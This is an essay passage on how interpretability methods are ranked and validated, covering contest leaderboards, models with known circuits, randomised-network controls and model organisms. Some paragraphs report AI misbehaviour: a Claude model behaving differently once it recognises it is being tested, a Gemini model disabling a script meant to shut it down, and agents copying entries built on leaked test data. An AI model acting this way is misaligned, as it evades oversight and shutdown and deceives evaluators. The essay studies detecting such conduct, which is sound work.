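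The record track had reached about the same score within five days, and its best result by the deadline was 1.058. In a single table, the best non-record entry would have been far from the top, so the separate track gave unusual methods some visibility. It may not have caused people to build them, though. OpenAI says that AI coding agents made speculative ideas much easier to try, and a sponsor provided $1 million of computing power. OpenAI also used the contest to look for talented researchers, which gave entrants another reason to show original work.

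The record track's rules had a clearer effect on how entrants measured their models. The rules allowed another ten minutes for evaluation, and Mintlify's *Record submissions* encouraged entrants to push evaluation as aggressively as training. The baseline split the test text into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the model had to predict the start of each block with almost no context. Entrants instead moved a 1,024-token window forward 64 tokens at a time, which gave each scored token 960 tokens of context.

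Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) found in *Parameter Golf* that this lowered the score by 0.032 without any change to the model, which is about a fifth of the total improvement over the contest. It also took 16 times as many runs of the model, which would have been harder to fit in if evaluation had shared the ten minutes for training.

Another successful approach combined the neural network with a table of which words or characters tend to follow short sequences:

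P = λ·P(network) + (1 − λ)·P(table)

If the network gives the right next token a probability of 0.4, the table gives it 0.8 and λ is 0.75, the combined probability is 0.5. Encoding that token then takes 1 bit instead of 1.32. Such tables are decades older than modern language models, but they suited a contest with a tight limit on size because they are compact and need no training.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar also tried to work out which techniques were responsible for good scores. They compared the average scores of entries with and without each technique, first among all 1,430 entries with usable scores and then among the 429 that scored below 1.10. A positive number means that entries with the technique did better:

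| Technique | Entries using it | Difference, all entries | Difference, strong entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with fallback to shorter sequences | 28 | 0.180 | 0.080 |
| GPTQ, a way to compress weights | 664 | 0.155 | slightly negative |
| Brotli file compression | 310 | 0.149 | slightly negative |
| Reusing layers several times | 405 | 0.079 | slightly negative |
| Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to attention | 50 | 0.076 | 0.025 to 0.032 |

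GPTQ looks very effective across all entries partly because it became standard as the contest went on, so the entries without it were mostly early and weak. Among strong entries, most techniques show little or no advantage. The table with fallback still shows an advantage, but few entries used it, and the developers reported most of the scores themselves. Neither comparison proves what a technique would do on its own, because entrants changed several things at once.

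The same mistake would be easy to make on MIB, where many entries build on the supplied code. A method's popularity among top entries is weak evidence that it caused their high scores.

OpenAI also found that coding agents spread ideas quickly, whether or not the ideas followed the rules. Many submissions were small changes to the current leading entries, which often helped to refine a good technique. But when an invalid entry had an unusually strong score, other agents sometimes copied it. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 entries whose scores were low enough to make them suspect leaked test data. OpenAI received hundreds of submissions on some days and had to build an AI system to flag entries for human review. Interpretability contests that allow agents may need similar checks well before they have thousands of human participants.

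### Scores that fell and an order that held

A leaderboard can still be useful if such tricks and test-set quirks change the scores more than they change the order of the entries. The best-known evidence for this comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Researchers had reused its test images for years and might have unintentionally fitted their models to them. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

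Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, but the order of the models hardly changed. A gain on the old test also went with a slightly larger gain on the new one. If the relationship were

new accuracy = 1.1 × old accuracy − 20

then models with 70% and 80% on the old test would have 57% and 68% on the new one. Both scores drop a lot, but the better model's lead grows from 10 points to 11.

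If fitting to the old images had caused the drop, the top models should have lost the most accuracy, because their developers had years of feedback on those images. Instead, they lost slightly less than weaker models. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. This is good evidence that heavy reuse of a test set does not necessarily ruin a ranking, even though theory allows for that in the worst case.

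Hardt makes a broader case for rankings. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and reports that he considers them broken but fixable. A ranking depends much less than a score on how hard the test questions are, because every model faces the same questions.

Language models are harder to compare than image classifiers because their developers train them on different data, and some get much more training relevant to a given test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) gave 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. The models' rankings then became much more similar across benchmarks, which shows that differences in relevant training had caused part of the earlier disagreement.

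Interpretability leaderboards can apply the lesson of equal preparation directly. In MIB, the masks over SAE features and over raw dimensions already learn from the same labelled examples. Organisers could also repeat Recht and colleagues' experiment by writing new prompts for each task and checking whether the methods still rank in the same order.

That experiment would show whether a ranking depends on particular prompts, but not whether higher-ranked methods give more correct explanations. Recht and colleagues had correct labels for their new pictures, but the correct circuits for new prompts would be unknown. MIB's two circuit scores, CPR and CMD, also favour different methods in some columns, so the CPR ranking could stay the same on entirely new prompts and still have a different top method from the CMD ranking.

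## Tests of whether a high score marks a correct explanation

Researchers can test methods against a correct answer by training a model to contain a circuit they chose, then checking which methods find it. For MIB, Mueller and colleagues trained such a model on the Mary and John task. They followed InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues' 2024 set of models with known circuits.

### A model with an answer key

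The researchers trained the model to complete the sentences correctly. They also trained it so that swapping activations inside the chosen circuit would change its answer as it would under the intended algorithm, while swapping activations outside the circuit would leave the answer the same. The model is smaller than GPT-2 small, with six layers of four attention heads each, and contains a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

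Since they knew the true edges, Mueller and colleagues could score methods on this model without using faithfulness. They calculated AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit has a higher importance score than a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A perfect method gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5 on average. The table sets these results beside CMD, where lower is better, for IOI on two ordinary models:

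| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Edge attribution patching, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| UGS (mask learning) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching, counterfactuals | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
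| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Exact edge patching has the best CMD on GPT-2 but the worst AUROC for recovering the known circuit, below even the random scores. Information flow routes, a method that compares vectors without intervening on the model, finds the known circuit as well as EAP-IG-inputs does, but its CMD on GPT-2 is 14 times as high. Across all ten methods in the full table, the rank correlation between performance on AUROC and on GPT-2 CMD is about zero, rising to 0.35 when exact edge patching is excluded. The correlation with performance on Qwen-2.5 CMD is much higher, at 0.65 for all ten methods.

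These numbers don't prove that CMD rewards wrong circuits, because they come from different models. Exact edge patching might find the correct circuit in GPT-2 but not in the small model. To settle this, someone would have to calculate CMD on the model with the known circuit and check whether the methods with the best CMD also find the most edges of that circuit.

Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact edge patching, which could explain part of the result, but noise should pull AUROC towards 0.5, and 0.28 is well below that. The method ranked true edges systematically low, and reversing its list would give 0.72. One possible cause is sorting by signed effect, which puts real edges that work against the right answer at the bottom because their effects are negative. The model is so small that repeating the test with more examples should take little compute.

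Unlike CMD, AUROC requires no replacement activations at the scoring stage. On AUROC, the version with averages does slightly better than the one with counterfactuals. The gap of 0.05 may be noise, since the random scores missed 0.5 by about as much, but counterfactuals no longer have the large advantage they had on GPT-2. That advantage therefore probably arose largely because MIB tests circuits with counterfactual activations.

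A single synthetic model with a known circuit can refute a general claim that a method recovers circuits, but a good result on it is weaker evidence for that claim, because training removed the influence of everything outside the circuit, whereas GPT-2 has backup heads. Methods might also rank in a different order on a second model with a different circuit. None of MIB's eleven ranked columns uses a known circuit. Adding a column based on several synthetic models with known circuits would reward developers for finding true edges, although some might then tune their methods to the quirks of those models.

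### What a flexible featurizer can find

MIB's variable track lets entrants use any invertible featurizer, however complex. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this freedom can make a perfect score meaningless. For any algorithm and any model that solve the same task, some featurizer will match the two under fairly mild conditions.

Two of the conditions matter most. Every prompt must produce a distinct vector at each layer, and for every possible answer, some vector at that layer must make the model give it. A sufficiently flexible featurizer can then identify the prompt from its vector, compute the algorithm's answer after a swap, and output a vector that makes the model give that answer. This means the featurizer carries out the algorithm, while the model only reads out the result. In principle, an algorithm that adds by carrying the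 one and another that looks up every sum in a table could both score 100% on the same model.

The theorem also requires that the set of possible inputs be countable, as it is for text, and that the model solve the task and have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Because the theorem already assumes a model that solves the task, MIB's 75% accuracy rule offers no protection against its result.

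A proof that such a featurizer exists doesn't show that anyone could train one, so Sutter and colleagues tried to do so. Their first task gives a small network two pairs of vectors, and the correct answer is yes if the vectors match within both pairs or within neither. With a linear featurizer, as in DAS, swaps worked much less well at the third layer than at earlier layers, which looks like evidence about where the network makes its comparisons. With a non-linear featurizer, swaps worked almost perfectly at every layer. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex featurizer scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

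They then used the Mary and John task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task, but a non-linear featurizer scored 100% on untrained models of every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer featurizer was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model only began to succeed around step 3,000. A linear featurizer's score roughly followed the model's accuracy and approached perfect only in the fully trained model.

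The non-linear featurizer failed when the test names differed from the training names. It had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general variable. This supports MIB's decision to put new names in the private IOI set. Testing on new values is harder for arithmetic because the dataset already covers every pair of numbers up to two digits, so organisers would have to withhold some numbers from the training data.

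Entrants could also train the same kind of featurizer on an untrained copy of the model. Suppose a linear featurizer scores 90% on the trained model and 50% on the untrained copy, while a non-linear one scores 99% and 97%. The non-linear featurizer would rank higher on MIB, but the linear one would be better evidence that the trained model represents the variable. Entrants could also train the featurizer on a variable with arbitrary values to test how well it can memorise them. Finally, they could publish accuracy at several levels of featurizer complexity to show how much each increase adds.

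Sutter and colleagues do not think any of this fully solves the problem. Researchers had the same argument about probes for years and never agreed on how much complexity to allow. Limiting the track to linear featurizers would remove the trivial solutions, but there is strong evidence that models encode some concepts non-linearly, which a linear method could miss.

The results are a reason not to rank linear and non-linear featurizers together on accuracy alone. Separate categories would help, and so would a column for the score on an untrained copy of the model. That column could show how much of the gain from the non-linear entries of 2025 came from flexibility. It would also help with multi-layer methods. If moving from one layer to three raises the score by 20 points on the trained model and by 18 on the untrained copy, most of the improvement probably comes from the extra freedom to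 fit the test.

### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans in the usual way. The analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability methods often make similar errors. They propose testing every explanation against an explicit alternative, such as that the method would do just as well on a network with random weights.

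To run the test, a researcher applies the method to the real model, then to B randomised versions of it, and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 randomised versions, none of which matches the real model, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty such versions are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

Méloux and colleagues trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better at any layer than probes trained on randomised versions of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers of the real model beat those on the randomised versions.

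The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. Much of this information is in the words themselves; for example, "the" is nearly always an article. It therefore survives a pass through layers with random weights. The comparison separates what the trained model adds from what was already in its input.

Trained models can pass the test. In a third experiment, probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The initial word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. With random layers, this fell to 38% by the last layer, while trained layers raised it slightly. In the final layers, the difference between trained and random layers was far too large to be due to chance.

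The simplest way for a leaderboard to apply the rule would be to add a second row for each method, showing its score on randomised networks. This would work well for featurizers and SAEs. Other researchers have found apparently interpretable SAE features in transformers with random weights, so an automated interpretability score like SAEBench's is hard to judge without such a row.

Circuits are harder to test against an untrained model. Such a model has no preference for the right name, so the denominator in MIB's faithfulness formula is close to zero and the score becomes unstable. Méloux and colleagues list milder alternatives, such as randomising a single block of the model or using a partly trained version. But MIB's organisers couldn't run these tests on the entries they receive, because circuit entrants don't have to submit their code. MIB does include a control that picks edges at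 random from the trained model, but this only shows whether a method beats an arbitrary circuit.

### Two circuits with the same score

A method can pass the random-network test and still give only half an explanation. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny model whose input is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher tests a circuit by setting every component outside it to zero, the circuit with only A, the circuit with only B, and the circuit with both all reproduce the model perfectly.

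A rule that prefers smaller circuits makes things worse because it discards the only complete answer. It also leaves A and B tied, and no reasonable preference can choose between them because they are interchangeable.

More varied interventions can solve the problem. If the researcher forces A to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts the output correctly in every such case.

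MIB's rule of replacing activations with their counterfactual values can expose a missing pathway that setting activations to zero would hide. Suppose the input is 0 and the counterfactual input is 1. When the evaluation code tests the circuit with only A, it gives B its counterfactual value of 1. The output is then 1 instead of 0, so the incomplete circuit fails.

In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions would expose every duplicate pathway. When several explanations fit equally well, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all of them. MIB's circuit track doesn't allow for this, since it scores one circuit at each size.

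### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

Even when the answer is known, a test's result may depend on how researchers put that answer into the model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) studied this with model organisms, which are models that researchers train to behave oddly in order to test whether a method uncovers the behaviour.

They chose three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts. They trained each behaviour into two small language models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. Some versions learned from example conversations, some from invented documents such as news articles, and some through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a better and a worse answer. They used each approach both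 with and without unrelated data mixed in.

All six methods add the behaviour to a finished model. For the seventh, the integrated version, Szablewski and colleagues repeated the DPO stage of the model's original training with less than 2.5% of the data changed or added. The model therefore learned the behaviour along with everything else, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident.

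A behaviour that a model shows more often may be easier to find, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the versions showed it about equally often. The cake models, for instance, mostly gave false facts in 23% to 32% of answers about baking. Szablewski and colleagues then applied four interpretability techniques. One was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They used prompts unrelated to the behaviour and checked how often a second language model could identify the behaviour from the oracle's answers:

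| Models | Behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| All directly trained versions | 41.1% |
| Integrated versions only | 10.8% |
| Students of models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models trained with DPO | 5.6% |

The "students" are additional models that learned the behaviour by training on another model's answers. A student and its teacher always came from different model families. Students of DPO models were about as hard to interpret as the integrated versions but took far less computation to make, so they would be a practical addition to a benchmark.

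The ranking of training methods by how hard their models were to interpret changed with the behaviour, the base model and the interpretability technique. The integrated version was usually among the hardest to interpret with oracles and steering, but for Italian food it was not especially hard for the logit lens, which converts activations directly into likely words. A benchmark made only of such models could make the logit lens look better, relative to the other two techniques, than a different set of models would. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, at least for the cake models, so the changes in ranking are unlikely to be random noise from training.

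In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo, mixing in unrelated data lowered accuracy substantially twice, raised it substantially twice and had little effect in the other four. Earlier work had suggested that such mixing reliably makes a behaviour harder to find, but organisers who want a harder test can't count on it.

The reported scores also depend on the choice of layer. Szablewski and colleagues give each oracle score at the better of two layers and the other scores at the best of three. Luck raises the scores less with so few layers than in a search over 26, but the training methods could still rank differently at a layer chosen in advance.

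The techniques generally worked better when they could compare a model with its version from before the behaviour was added. This fits the results of the 2024 trojan contest and supports putting methods that need a reference model in a separate category from those that don't.

The study used small models and only three behaviours, so the size of the effects may not carry over to larger systems. It still gives organisers good reason not to rank methods on a single model organism. The same caution applies to ranking methods on MIB's one model with a known circuit.

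### Judging explanations by their use

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and the rest of Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a different kind of test in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had given up on fully reverse-engineering models and recommended judging research by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a larger goal, such as detecting deception in future models. Success on a good proxy task would convince researchers that they had made progress towards the larger goal.

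The main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing tests, apparently because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in its activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. This simple steering worked at least as well as SAEs, despite the years of work on SAEs.

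Nanda and colleagues also advise trying the simplest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, they read its written reasoning and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they clarified in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they did not need to look at its activations.

This approach is a reason to prefer leaderboards open to every kind of method, including prompting, over those limited to one family. It also casts doubt on MIB's choice of models. Nanda and colleagues don't consider GPT-2 small a good default for research, because it is so different from current models that its quirks may not generalise. They have similar reservations about model organisms.

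A test of usefulness still needs controls. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the direction Anthropic subtracted might have contained something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused the behaviour that the audit seemed to reveal. They don't think this happened. One way to check is to subtract unrelated directions of the same size. Méloux and colleagues argue more generally that a test of usefulness can also produce false positives, or "dead salmons", if it has no alternative to compare against.

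### The case for understanding

A few days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that understanding a mechanism can settle questions that behaviour can't, such as whether a model is secretly pursuing its own aims. He compares this to using a debugger on a faulty program instead of printing a few values at a time. He also argues that future systems will probably differ a lot from today's, and that researchers have a better chance of predicting when a technique will fail on them if they know why it works.

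Nanda and colleagues agree that curiosity-driven research may produce the most important discoveries and that some researchers should pursue it, but they think too many already do. One critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, doubts that anyone can plan for such discoveries, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them.

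A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the ambitious goal is difficult because nobody could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and because answering even one question about it requires ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that would change the answer. Backup components like those found in GPT-2 make such structure hard to rule out in practice.

Gao believes researchers can measure progress towards understanding, but his account shows why a leaderboard might not be a good way to do it. He reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of faithfulness that he and others can think of. On a leaderboard that used those measures, every entry would tie, so organisers who want a ranking have to choose a weaker measure. Gao also notes that researchers have little reason to adopt a stricter measure if it would make their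 results look no more impressive than earlier ones. He thinks the field should give more credit for rigour.

His own team recently produced work that such credit might reward. They trained new models with very sparse connections and found circuits for simple behaviours that need only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The IOI circuit, by comparison, has 26 heads with 64 channels each. They also used a somewhat stricter test, replacing every activation outside the circuit with its average over all the training text instead of over one task. MIB's circuit track couldn't rank this result because it accepts circuits only for its own four models, and Gao's team trained new ones to be easier to interpret.

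### When a proxy task becomes a track

Nanda and colleagues warn that proxy tasks can fail in the same way as other measures. A lie detector that only recognises statements like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss real deception. They advise researchers to check regularly for ways a method could succeed at a task without achieving its goal, and to change the task when this happens. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review, identifies this gap between task and goal as the main risk of the approach. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is more pessimistic and argues that once researchers score both understanding and performance, they end up prioritising performance.

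The risk is greater on a public leaderboard because organisers can't drop a proxy task as easily as a research team can when the task stops being informative. Changing a task makes its old scores incomparable with new ones, and entrants may have spent months on the old version. ARC did change the shape of its networks between phases, but it could announce each phase as a new contest.

One of Nanda and colleagues' favourite proxy tasks shows how a high score could fail to mark a correct explanation. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. The teams also had a dataset that included a small number of obviously suspicious training documents. Nanda and colleagues point out that some of the successful solutions amounted to an elaborate search for those documents, even though the task seems to be about understanding. If organisers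 turned this into a track with a fixed dataset, a better search tool might be the quickest way to the top. Withholding the training data would prevent this, and hiding a different goal in a new model for each round would make it harder to tune a method to the previous round.
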